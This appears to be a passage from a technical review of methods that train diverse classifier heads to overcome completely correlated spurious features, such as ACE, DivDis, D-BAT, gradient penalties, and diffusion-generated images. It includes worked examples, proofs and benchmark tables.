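Two heads can disagree about a bird in two ways. In the (0, 1) case, head 1 predicts "landbird" and head 2 predicts "waterbird", and in the (1, 0) case they do the reverse. ACE treats these cases as separate groups and gives each a lower bound, r₀₁ or r₁₀. In a batch of n unlabeled images, the quota for the first group is k₀₁ = ⌊n r₀₁⌋, which is n r₀₁ rounded down, and the quota for the second is calculated the same way.

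Each training step has two parts. First, with the network held fixed, ACE computes the probability p₁(0 | x) p₂(1 | x) for every image x in the batch and selects the k₀₁ images with the highest values. It gives each of them a pair of hard labels, meaning definite classes instead of probabilities: 0 for head 1 and 1 for head 2. It fills the other group in the same way, using p₁(1 | x) p₂(0 | x) and the opposite labels. Then, with these selections held fixed, it updates the network to reduce

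L_ACE = (1/k₀₁) Σ −ln [p₁(0 | x) p₂(1 | x)] + (1/k₁₀) Σ −ln [p₁(1 | x) p₂(0 | x)],

where each sum runs over the images selected for that group. The full objective adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to both heads' cross-entropy on the source labels. The next batch gets a new selection from the updated network.

ACE uses a form of self-training, in which a model learns from labels it assigned itself. For each selected image, ACE picks one of the two ways the heads can disagree and trains both heads toward confident predictions, whereas D-BAT's loss adds the probabilities of the two ways before taking the logarithm. ACE's approach discourages the blends of two features that Daniels and colleagues suspect DivDis learns.

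### One step on ten images

Suppose both heads already fit the source labels and mostly follow the background, but head 1 has also learned a little about the birds. The table gives invented probabilities for a batch of ten target images. It also lists the kinds of image for the reader, but ACE has no access to them.

| Image | Head 1, "waterbird" | Head 2, "waterbird" | Probability of (0, 1) | Probability of (1, 0) |
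|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Landbird on land | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 2. Landbird on land | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 3. Landbird on land | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 4. Landbird on land | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5. Waterbird on water | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 6. Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 7. Waterbird on water | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 8. Landbird on water | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
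| 9. Landbird on water | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| 10. Waterbird on land | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

Splitting a total bound of 0.2 evenly gives each group a bound of 0.1 and a quota of one image. Image 8 has the highest probability of (0, 1), so its hard labels are "landbird" for head 1 and "waterbird" for head 2. Image 10 has the highest probability of (1, 0), so its hard labels are "waterbird" for head 1 and "landbird" for head 2. The loss is −ln 0.36 − ln 0.32 = 1.02 + 1.14 = 2.16.

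The heads agree on the more probable class for all ten images, so a count of disagreements would miss the small differences in confidence that ACE uses. Suppose the update shifts each head's log-odds on the two selected images by the gap between its hard label and its probability. On image 8, head 1's probability of "waterbird" then falls from 0.60 to 0.45, while head 2's rises from 0.90 to 0.91. On image 10, head 1's rises from 0.40 to 0.55, while head 2's falls from 0.20 to 0.17. The heads now disagree on both images, and head 1 classifies both birds correctly.

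Image 9 has no direct effect on this step because the quota is full. The step may still help with image 9, since it resembles image 8 and the heads share most of the network. Images 1 to 7 do not contribute to the loss either, so nothing pushes the heads to disagree about an ordinary landbird in a forest. If head 2 had been the one slightly sensitive to birds, the heads' roles would have been reversed. In either case, a later step has to establish which head to use.

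### Raising the bound gradually

Self-training can reinforce its own mistakes. If image 3 had had the highest probability of (1, 0), ACE would have trained head 1 to call a landbird on land a waterbird, and would have made the next selection with a worse network. Daniels and colleagues therefore start the bound at zero and raise it by the same amount each epoch until it reaches the chosen value, so only the clearest candidates affect the heads early in training.

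Compared with training ACE without this schedule, using it helped substantially at low mix rates when the final bound was 0.5, but only modestly when the bound was 0.1. This is plausibly because a final bound of 0.5 is too high for datasets with low mix rates, and raising the bound gradually gives the heads time to separate along the right features before the quota exceeds the number of conflicting images.

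### When the correct pair has the lowest loss

Suppose one head classifies images by the bird and the other by the background, both with certainty. Daniels and colleagues prove that this correct pair has an ACE loss of zero, the lowest possible value, exactly when neither group's bound exceeds that group's true share of the target data. The correct pair gives every landbird on water a probability of 1 for (0, 1) and every other image 0. If the quota is no larger than the number of landbirds on water, all the selected images belong to the group and the loss is zero. If the quota is larger, the selection must include an image from outside the group, and the correct pair has a positive loss on that image.

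ACE therefore tolerates a range of mix rates, whereas the corresponding results for DivDis and D-BAT each hold at a single rate. But other pairs of heads can also reach zero loss. If half of the target images are conflicting and the total bound is 0.1, two heads need to disagree on only a fifth of those images to fill the quotas. They could disagree only about dark photographs, for example. A lower bound is less likely to penalize the correct pair but rules out fewer other pairs, which may be why the version with a bound of 0.1 lost accuracy as the mix rate rose.

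A bound that is too high harms training more directly, because it gives a head wrong labels. Three of the ten images in the table are conflicting, and only one of those is a waterbird on land. With a total bound of 0.4, each group has a quota of two. The (0, 1) group correctly takes images 8 and 9, but the (1, 0) group takes images 10 and 3, so head 1 gets the label "waterbird" for a landbird on land. The source labels train head 1 to predict "landbird" on such images. Training must then compromise between the two losses, unless the network can use some difference between source and target images to satisfy both.

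The proof treats the whole target dataset as one batch, but in practice the number of examples from each group varies between batches. The experiments on images and text used 64 unlabeled examples per batch. If the true mix rate is 0.1, split evenly between the two groups, and the bound is also 0.1, each group has a quota of three. We calculate that about 37% of random batches would contain fewer than three examples of a given group. Setting the bound somewhat below the expected mix rate is therefore prudent.

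### Unequal groups

Splitting the bound evenly works badly when one kind of conflict is much rarer than the other. In the target data of Waterbirds-CC, landbirds on water make up 40% of the images and waterbirds on land 10%. The two conflicting groups make up 49% and 1% of the hair-color version of CelebA-CC, and 3% and 47% of the two-class MultiNLI-CC. A total bound of 0.5 would require 25% for each group, more than the smaller group contains in any of these datasets. Even a total bound of 0.1, which would require 5% for each group, is too high for the smaller group in CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC.

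For these datasets, Daniels and colleagues use a combined loss, with one quota for both kinds of disagreement. In the batch of ten, a combined quota of two would select images 8 and 9, the two most probable disagreements, even though both are landbirds on water. In their tests, separate quotas did better on the three balanced datasets, and the combined quota did better on the three unbalanced ones. The choice had a large effect on accuracy, so the user needs a rough idea of how common the conflicts are and how evenly they split between the two kinds.

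The proposition covers only separate quotas. The same argument shows that the correct pair reaches zero under a combined quota if the total bound does not exceed the total mix rate, but the pair made up of the "both" and "either" rules can now reach zero too. These two rules disagree on every conflicting image, always in the same direction. Separate quotas exclude this pair because one of the groups would have no suitable images, but a combined quota allows it.

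The user can also set the quotas using more specific knowledge. If only one kind of conflict is possible, the user can drop the other group, as Daniels and colleagues do in an experiment on detecting tampered measurements.

### Concepts separated by gaps in the data

ACE also assumes that human concepts are separated by regions with little data. For example, there would be many clear landbirds and many clear waterbirds, but few images in between. Training on image 8 helps with other landbirds on water only if the network extends the new labels to them but not to images of another kind. Daniels and colleagues assume that the gaps between concepts make this happen.

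In the theory of learning from partly labeled data, this is called the cluster assumption. *High-dimensional Semi-supervised Classification via the Fermat Distance* (2026) defines a cluster as a connected region where data are dense, and assumes that throughout each cluster the probability of class 1 stays above ½ by some margin or below it by some margin. A boundary between the classes then never has to cut through a cluster. ACE requires more, because each cluster must have a single label for the background as well as for the bird.

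The four-quadrant task shows what the assumption contributes. Two rules with straight boundaries on either side of the diagonal both fit the source labels. One assigns class 1 when x₂ < 1.25x₁, and the other when x₂ < 0.8x₁. If the target points fill the square evenly, the rules disagree on a fifth of the points in each of the two conflicting quadrants. Each kind of disagreement then covers 5% of the whole square, which is just enough to satisfy ACE with a total bound of 0.1. Yet the better rule is right on only 80% of the square, compared with 75% for the diagonal.

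Before testing ACE on the task, Daniels and colleagues replaced its evenly spread points with four tight clusters, one in the middle of each quadrant, to resemble features separated by gaps. The same two boundaries lie well away from every cluster. The first rule is unchanged, but it is now right on essentially all the points because there are none left in the regions where it is wrong. The clustered task is therefore a reasonable test of whether ACE works when its assumption holds, but not of what happens when the assumption fails.

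A higher bound can partly compensate for the lack of gaps in the data. With evenly spread points and a total bound of 0.5, two straight boundaries can fill both quotas only if they disagree on all of both conflicting quadrants, so the only possible pair is the true rule and the spurious one. But this requires setting the bound to the true mix rate, which ACE was meant to make unnecessary.

Evidence from ordinary classification also suggests that the assumption matters. *Semi-supervised Classification for Noisy Functional Data with Application to Astronomical Spectra* (2026) tested classifiers whose distance measure depends on the density of the data. On three kinds of simulated data that met the cluster assumption, methods that used unlabeled data did better than the others in nearly all settings. On a fourth kind, where the best boundary did not lie in a sparse region, the density-based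 classifiers did worse than two alternatives. Each of these classifiers learns only one labeling, so the result applies to ACE only by analogy.

How well photographs meet the assumption probably depends on the feature. Cars and trucks may form distinct groups, but wavy hair and big lips, which serve as features in some versions of CelebA-CC, vary by degree. ACE's results show that it can work on photographs, but not that gaps in the data are the reason.

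If the gaps were wide enough, a much simpler method might work. A reader commenting on *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*, a post announcing an earlier test set, suggested sorting the unlabeled images into four clusters and using the labeled images to identify two of them. The other two clusters can be given opposite labels in two ways, and each way produces one classifier. The commenter did not expect this to win a benchmark, because the clustering step doesn't use the information the labels provide about the first two groups.

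### Estimating the mix rate

Daniels and colleagues also tried to infer a suitable bound from the unlabeled data. They train ACE repeatedly with different bounds and compare its loss on held-out source and target data. Because the loss averages over the selected images in each group, a larger bound does not automatically raise it. In theory, the loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise as ACE starts to select images that don't belong in those groups. The best choice is the highest bound before that rise.

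They tested this on the two paired-image sets, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, varying both the total bound and the bound for the smaller group. The loss gave a very strong signal of the mix rate on the paired images and a moderately strong one on the photographs. To turn the signal into a decision, they took the highest bound whose validation loss fell within the lowest 20% or so. (The paper describes this cutoff once as a percentile and once as a share of the range, which are different rules.)

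Daniels and colleagues say they chose the cutoff ad hoc, using oracle information about the true mix rate and test performance. A user with only unlabeled target data would have neither. The experiment therefore shows that the validation loss contains information about the mix rate, but not that this rule would find a good bound on a new dataset. The procedure also takes many training runs.

Even with a good cutoff, the estimate of the mix rate can be too high. The loss shows how many target images the heads can disagree about without contradicting the source labels, which matches the mix rate only if the network cannot use some unrelated difference between source and target images. If the target photographs came from a different camera, the heads might learn to disagree about any photograph taken with it, including ordinary ones of landbirds on land. Daniels and colleagues raise a similar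 concern about possible replacements for their procedure, such as detectors of unusual inputs, which might flag images from a new setting even when bird and background still match. To reduce disagreement over unrelated features more generally, they suggest penalizing differences between the network's representations of source and target data.

Source data alone would be a worse basis for tuning ACE. Across the experiments, lower validation loss on the source went with higher test error, so the usual practice of choosing the settings with the lowest validation loss would tend to select the wrong ones.

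### Concept extrapolation

ACE grew out of earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors. In 2020 he used the term "model splintering" for what happens when features that made sense in one model of the world stop making sense in another. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, call the remedy concept extrapolation, which means safely extending a concept, feature or goal from the context where it was defined to a more general one. They argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, requires this ability. According to the guide *Concept extrapolation key posts*, it is required because training data are never enough to determine how a concept should extend.

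Complete correlation is a small, measurable case of the problem. Aligned AI, an Oxford company that Armstrong founded with fellow ACE author Rebecca Gorman, built a test for it called HappyFaces. Every labeled smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written across it and every other labeled face has "SAD", while the unlabeled images include all four combinations. The task is to learn one classifier for the expression and one for the word. The scoring, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation*, favors methods that succeed with fewer conflicting images. Aligned AI reported 92.5% accuracy at a mix rate of 10% for a method it had not yet published. Interest in low mix rates therefore predates the ACE paper.

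The name ACE was already in use in 2023, when an article in *Fortune* (Kahn, 2023) described a method that Aligned AI had tested on CoinRun, a video game in which the training levels always place the coin at the right-hand end. Agents trained on those levels often run to the right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. After 50 examples with the coin in other positions, the company's agent collected it 72% of the time, compared with 59% for the best earlier software. The article describes the method as forming two hypotheses about the objective and testing which fits the new data, but gives too little detail to tell whether it used the loss published in 2025.

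Aligned AI has a commercial interest in these results. It partly funded the 2025 paper, which a grant from the US National Institute on Aging also supported. Kahn reported in 2023 that the company had a patent pending on its ACE method as it then existed, and that investors had valued the company at $24 million.

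## Diversity without unlabeled data from the target setting

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all train on unlabeled images, some of which must show the core feature and the spurious attribute in conflict. Someone who builds a bird classifier before setting up any cameras may have no such images. Researchers have tried to avoid needing them by penalizing models for responding to the same parts of the input as each other, using unlabeled images of other things, and making new images from the training set.

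### Penalizing similar input gradients

A classifier's input gradient lists, for each input value, how much the score of the predicted class would change if that value changed slightly. On a photograph of a gull at sea, a network that follows the background has large gradient entries at the water, and a network that follows the bird has them at the gull. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, used this difference to diversify models with labeled training images alone. They train several classifiers in parallel on the usual loss and add the penalty

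λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ),

where hₖ is the kth training input, gᵢ is classifier i's score for its predicted class, and the dot product is large when two gradients are long and point the same way. The inputs can be raw pixels or the features that a pretrained network extracts from them.

A penalty at the training points can affect predictions elsewhere because, close to a training input hₖ,

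gᵢ(h) ≈ gᵢ(hₖ) + (h − hₖ) · ∇gᵢ(hₖ).

Training on the same labels makes the first term similar for every model. If the gradients differ, the second term differs too, and the predictions separate as h moves away from the training data. But the approximation holds only near the training data, and an image of a gull in a forest may be far from every image in Waterbirds-CC.

Teney and colleagues first trained their models in sequence, as D-BAT does, but each new model differed only slightly from the last. On images containing a handwritten digit, the new model would use another pixel of the same digit. Training all the models together worked better, though Pagliardini and colleagues found the opposite for D-BAT.

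The user also has to decide how many models to train. One model may blend the core feature with a spurious one if there are too few, while too many may split the core feature, so that one model uses a bird's beak and another its wings. Teney and colleagues don't guarantee that any of the models will be good, and they point out that choosing among them still requires outside information.

### Orthogonal gradients with the same information

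Pagliardini and colleagues object that two networks can have orthogonal gradients in many ways and still encode identical information. For example, suppose two neighboring pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the same brightness in every natural photograph. One model uses only x₁ and has the gradient (1, 0), and another uses only x₂ and has the gradient (0, 1). The dot product of the gradients is zero, but the models agree on every photograph.

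They tested the 2021 penalty with two classifiers on their dataset that pairs zeros and ones with sevens and nines. Neither classifier learned either pair of digits well when the settings traded some accuracy for diversity. With settings that kept accuracy close to 100%, accuracy on images with a random simple digit improved only marginally. They add that using more than two classifiers might have given better results.

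The follow-up to the 2021 method starts from the same problem. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, call two models locally independent at an image if small random changes to the image affect their outputs independently. For very small Gaussian changes, the mutual information between the outputs is

−½ ln(1 − cos² θ),

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. It is zero when they are at right angles, so the new penalty is cos² θ, averaged over training images and pairs of models. DivDis also minimizes mutual information, but measures it across many target images instead of around each source image. The squared cosine also removes an oddity of the 2021 formula, whose dot product keeps falling as two opposing gradients get longer.

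A second penalty deals with the objection itself. For each model f, it adds

‖ proj(∇f(x)) − ∇f(x) ‖²,

where proj keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along directions in which natural images vary. In the two-pixel example, natural images vary only along (1, 1). The projection of (1, 0) is (½, ½), so the model that uses x₁ alone incurs a penalty of ½, and so does the other model. To avoid the penalty, both gradients would have to be multiples of (1, 1), but then they would be parallel. One of the models therefore has to use something else in the image.

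The 2022 method learns the natural directions by fitting a simple statistical model or a small generative network to unlabeled images, ideally of the kind expected at test time. The choice of images matters a great deal under complete correlation. If x₁ stood for the bird and x₂ for the background, the two would always change together in the training images of Waterbirds-CC, and the second penalty would discourage the separation we want. The main controlled experiment used the training and test images together, which covered every combination of features. The method therefore depended on having target images in that experiment, although it does not require disagreement on them.

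### Collages of four pictures

That experiment uses a dataset from the 2021 paper. Each image is a collage that combines four small gray pictures, which are a handwritten digit from MNIST, a house number from SVHN, a garment from Fashion-MNIST and a vehicle from CIFAR-10. In the training set, a collage of class 0 always contains a handwritten zero, a house number zero, a pullover and a car, and a collage of class 1 contains a handwritten one, a house number one, a coat and a truck. Each of the four pictures therefore predicts the label perfectly. In each of the four test sets, only one picture still matches the label and the other three are random.

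Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with the 2021 method on these collages, at the original size of 16 × 16 pixels and at 32 × 32. The table gives the best model's accuracy on each test set, where guessing would give 50%. The rows marked "rerun" come from Lee and colleagues' implementation of the 2021 method.

| Method | Size | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with only that picture predictive | 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
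| ERM, 32 random starts | 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 2021 method, 8 models | 16 × 16 | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 2021 method, 16 models | 16 × 16 | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| 2021 method, 96 models | 16 × 16 | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| 2021 method, 16 models, rerun | 16 × 16 | 99.7% | 86.3% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 16 × 16 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
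| 2021 method, 8 models, rerun | 32 × 32 | 99.5% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 49.7% |
| 2021 method, 16 models, rerun | 32 × 32 | 99.8% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 49.7% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 32 × 32 | 96.5% | 73.0% | 69.2% | 52.7% |

On the small collages, four DivDis heads do about as well on average as 8 or 16 separate models did in the 2021 paper. Lee and colleagues concede that the 2021 method does better with up to 96 models, but their own rerun suggests that it doesn't need that many. In the rerun, 16 models averaged 78.2% over the four test sets, compared with 78.5% for the original 96 models and 73.5% for DivDis.

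On the larger collages, models trained with the 2021 method used only the handwritten digit. Lee and colleagues think the method is sensitive to the number of input values, which rises from 256 to 1,024. This fits the objection about orthogonal gradients, because more pixels give the models more ways to differ without using another picture. DivDis compares predictions instead of gradients, and its results hardly changed.

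The comparison is uneven, though, because DivDis also had unlabeled collages in which the four pictures were unrelated, while the 2021 method had only the labeled training set. Unrelated pictures with equally common values suit DivDis particularly well, since four heads that each follow a different picture have zero mutual information. Even so, at either size, its best head for the vehicles was only a few points better than guessing.

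DivDis also needs far fewer parameters. The 16 separate models have 54,304 in total, about 15 times as many as the four heads. When Lee and colleagues made the models of the 2021 method share their lower layers, accuracy on the other three pictures fell to about 50%, even with 32 models. A possible explanation, given in the 2022 paper, is that a shared network that is still training can copy the same feature into several channels, and each classifier can then use a different copy. The gradients with respect to the channels are then orthogonal even though the classifiers all rely on the same feature.

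Teney and colleagues got much closer to the attainable accuracy in 2022. With eight models and both penalties, they averaged 76.2% over the four test sets. They then trained each model further without the penalties, masking every pixel to which another model was more sensitive. This raised the average to 84.8%, compared with 85.5% from training on data from each test setting. With the independence penalty alone, many models relied on only one or a few pixels, and even 1,024 models averaged only 71.9%. With both penalties, 4 to 24 models worked well, but more than 24 did not. The researchers had estimated that the collages vary in about 24 independent directions, which limits how many gradients can be both orthogonal and natural.

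With eight models, the 2021 paper reports an average of 73.7% for the original penalty, while the 2022 paper reports 64.2%. Lee and colleagues got 69.2% when they reran it with the same number of models. Results for small collections of models therefore seem to depend heavily on the implementation.

Lee and colleagues also tried the 2021 method on Waterbirds-CC with two models. The better model reached 33.4% worst-group accuracy, no better than the 34.8% of an ordinary two-member ensemble. Two models are very few for this method, but the result provides no evidence that gradient penalties can replace target images when the data are photographs.

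### Unlabeled images of other categories

D-BAT needs images on which its models can disagree, but these images don't have to show the categories the classifier must recognize. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this on Colored MNIST by training and testing on the digits 0 to 4 and using the digits 5 to 9, in random colors, as unlabeled data. They also tested it on the paired-image sets, using the unlabeled pairs mentioned earlier, in which frogs and cats, for example, replace the cars and trucks.

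| Dataset | Guessing | ERM | D-BAT, unseen categories | D-BAT, target images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 20% | 27.1% | 90.1% | 90.2% (ten digits) |
| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 50% | 52.9% | 89.0% | 94.8% |
| MNIST with CIFAR | 50% | 50.0% | 58.0% | 73.3% |

The two Colored MNIST results are not directly comparable, because the one with target images is for classifying all ten digits, where guessing gives 10% accuracy. The substitute images gave 86% of the improvement over ERM that target images gave on the clothing pairs, but only about a third of it on the vehicle pairs.

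Pagliardini and colleagues do not explain the 58.0%, but D-BAT's main limitation, described earlier, could produce it. The second model can match the first model's predictions on source images and reverse them on unlabeled ones. If the first model predicts from the digit here, the second could do the same when the photograph shows a car or a truck, and make the opposite prediction otherwise. All the test images show cars or trucks, so the second model would predict from the digit, which is random in those images, and be right half the time.

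Real target images prevent this shortcut because they also show cars and trucks, so the second model cannot use the category to tell when to reverse the digit.

D-BAT did well on the clothing pairs even though the same shortcut exists there, probably because the shortcut is harder to learn. A small network can probably tell a frog from a vehicle more easily than a car from a truck. But pullovers and shirts look a lot like coats, so a network that separates the unseen garments from the training garments must learn details that also help with coats and dresses. Similarly, a network can hardly separate the digits 5 to 9 from 0 to 4 without learning their shapes.

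Substitute images should therefore resemble the training images closely and differ mainly in how their features combine. For Waterbirds-CC, photographs of other bird species on mixed backgrounds would probably work better than photographs of furniture. The researchers still needed labeled validation images to choose the better model, so they removed the need for target images during training but not during model selection.

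### Examples made or selected from the training set

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried to generate the unlabeled examples. Starting from a training point x, they searched for a change δ, within a set size limit, that minimized the agreement loss between the two models at x + δ. In a two-dimensional task, this produced useful points outside the training data, and the second model learned a more complex boundary than the first. They report that the method does not work for images with deep networks. These networks are so sensitive to tiny changes that the search nearly always finds one that makes the models disagree, even though the picture still shows the same bird on the same background. The models can then satisfy the loss without learning a new feature.

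Another method is to select examples instead of altering them. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) encourages models to disagree on hard training images, and its experiments use ImageNet. Under complete correlation, selection alone cannot produce a conflict, so two models can disagree about a selected image only if one of them contradicts its label. Disagreement on hard images may still push a network toward other features, though nothing in those images favors the bird.

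### Images from a partly trained generator

A generative model can produce combinations that its training set lacks. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image step by step. A workshop paper from the previous month, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), had proposed the idea.

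Scimeca and colleagues trained the diffusion model only on images whose features were completely correlated. Early in training, the model often combined features in new ways, but its images did not look much like the data. Later, it produced recognizable images with some new combinations, such as a heart in a color that hearts never had in the training set. Late in training, it reproduced the data almost perfectly, including the correlation. This may be because the network learns what colors and shapes look like before it learns which ones go together. The data contain no evidence that the new combinations exist, so they come from the network's own tendencies.

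The stopping time also affects the mix rate of the generated images, because new combinations become rarer as training continues. Scimeca and colleagues measured this on simple colored shapes with a classifier trained on all combinations, which a user would not have. They found that a user could instead train ensembles on images generated at several stages of training and look for high diversity with little loss of accuracy on the original task.

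For the main experiments, they generated 3,000 images per dataset and trained ensembles of 100 networks to fit the source labels and disagree on the generated images. They tried five disagreement losses, one adapted from DivDis. Without a disagreement loss, all 100 networks relied on the same feature in each dataset. The table gives the share of networks that relied on another feature, as a range across the five losses. For comparison, the last column uses real images in which the features were not correlated.

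| Dataset | Feature used by all ERM networks | Share that switched, generated images | Share that switched, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites (simple shapes) | color | 4–11% | 1–16% |
| UTKFace (faces) | ethnicity | 2–23% | 6–38% |
| CelebA (faces) | pale skin | 0–9% | 0–14% |

Generated images can move some networks away from the simplest feature, but most still rely on it, and the best results with real images are usually better. With generated images, the loss adapted from DivDis moved only 6%, 2% and 0% of the networks. Average accuracy on the neglected features rose by 2.9% to 8.2% on the shapes, 3.4% to 5.0% on UTKFace and 0.5% to 2.0% on CelebA.

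A network counts as having switched if its accuracy is highest on the test set for another feature, even if that accuracy is low. Many of the networks also fitted the original task less well. Average accuracy on data like the training set fell from 92.0% to 81.6% with the loss that made 23% of the UTKFace networks switch, and from 85.7% to 65.0% with the loss that made 9% of the CelebA networks switch. Some of the diversity therefore comes from networks that no longer fit the source labels well, whereas DivDis and D-BAT are meant to find accurate alternatives.

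Scimeca and colleagues still used real correlation-breaking images to choose the weight of each disagreement loss. They trained on such images and monitored accuracy and diversity on a separate set of them. A user with only completely correlated data would have to set the weight another way. The amount of real data also affects the comparison in the table. When the researchers increased the number of real UTKFace images to match the size of the training set, the share of networks that switched under the loss adapted from DivDis rose from 6% to 24%.

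## What the architecture and pretraining must supply

A flexible network can satisfy a diversity loss in many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the core feature. Suitable unlabeled images rule out only some of these. Whether the network learns to recognize the kind of bird or some irrelevant difference between photographs therefore depends on which is easier for it to learn, and that depends on its architecture and pretraining.

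### Diverse hypotheses that are all wrong

Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity alone does not guarantee an accurate hypothesis. Their Proposition 2 states that for any true labeling of N unlabeled images into two classes, there is a set of 2N − 1 hypotheses in which any two agree on at most half of the images, yet none is right on more than half. This limit on agreement covers both founding methods, because two ideal DivDis heads agree on half of the unlabeled images and two ideal D-BAT models agree on none.

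Four images are enough to show how this works. Suppose all four show waterbirds, so the true labels are ++++, where + means "waterbird" and − means "landbird". The seven hypotheses are:

| Hypothesis | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | − | + | − | 50% |
| 2 | + | + | − | − | 50% |
| 3 | + | − | − | + | 50% |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | 50% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | 50% |
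| 6 | − | + | + | − | 50% |
| 7 | − | − | − | − | 0% |

Any two of the seven hypotheses agree on either two of the four images or none. For example, hypotheses 1 and 2 agree only on the first and last images, and hypotheses 1 and 4 agree on none. Four images have only 16 possible labelings, so someone who trained all seven hypotheses would have covered nearly half of them and still do no better than guessing.

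The table comes from a 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, a square array of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in half their positions. The four rows and their reversals make eight labelings, and removing the true one leaves seven. If the true labeling is not among the eight, we can flip the signs in some columns to make one row equal it. Flipping a column changes that sign in every labeling, so any two labelings agree as often as before.

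The same construction works whenever a Hadamard matrix of order N exists. This includes every power of two but not N = 3, where the proposition would need six labelings that differ this much but only four exist. Benoit and colleagues omit this restriction, which hardly matters for a large collection of images. They also prove a version for q classes, where q is prime and N is a power of q. In that version, there are qN − 1 hypotheses, any two of which agree on at most 1/q of the images, and none has an accuracy above 1/q.

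This is a worst case, and training may never find such a set. The proof also allows a hypothesis to give any label to any unlabeled image, even one that looks just like a source image. Suppose instead that two heads are right on all source-like images and disagree on all the others, and that source-like images make up half of the target data. Exactly one head is right on each conflicting image, so the better head is right on at least half of them, and its average accuracy is at least 75%. Its worst-group accuracy can still be zero. The "both" rule, for example, gets every waterbird on land wrong.

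### Regular labelings that are still wrong

Trained networks do not label unfamiliar images at random. Benoit and colleagues measured this with an agreement score. They labeled a set of images with one hypothesis, trained two new networks on those labels from different random initializations, and counted how often the networks agreed on other images. A labeling that follows a regular feature scores high because both networks can learn that feature.

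The test uses Waterbirds and a task made from CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 task, the true label divides the ten categories into two sets of five, and the spurious attribute is another labeling that networks learn easily. The label and the attribute match throughout the training data and are unrelated in the unlabeled data. The last column gives worst-group accuracy.

| Labeling | CIFAR-10, agreement score | CIFAR-10, accuracy | Waterbirds, agreement score | Waterbirds, worst group |
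|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random labels on target images | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| D-BAT, pretrained on ImageNet | – | – | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, pretrained on ImageNet | – | – | 0.86 | 81.3% |

Without pretraining, both methods found labelings about as regular as the true one, but on CIFAR-10 their accuracy was only 7 to 10 points above chance. Two other architectures gave similar results on CIFAR-10, with agreement scores of 0.85 to 0.90 and accuracies of 56% to 59%. The networks had apparently found features that other networks could also learn, but not the intended ones. On Waterbirds, pretraining slightly lowered the agreement score but raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy by 52 points. Since pretraining didn't make the labelings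 more regular, it must have changed which regular labeling the network found.

### Ten networks on two datasets

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. Each network was either a ResNet-50, which is convolutional, or a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Eight of the ten networks were pretrained on ImageNet, five of them without its labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on Office-Home, for D-BAT's second model and DivDis's better head.

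| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds-CC, ERM | Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | Office-Home, ERM | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV (no labels) | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 (no labels) | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
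| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE (no labels) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO (no labels) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, labels, adversarially robust | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
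| ViT-B/16, labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

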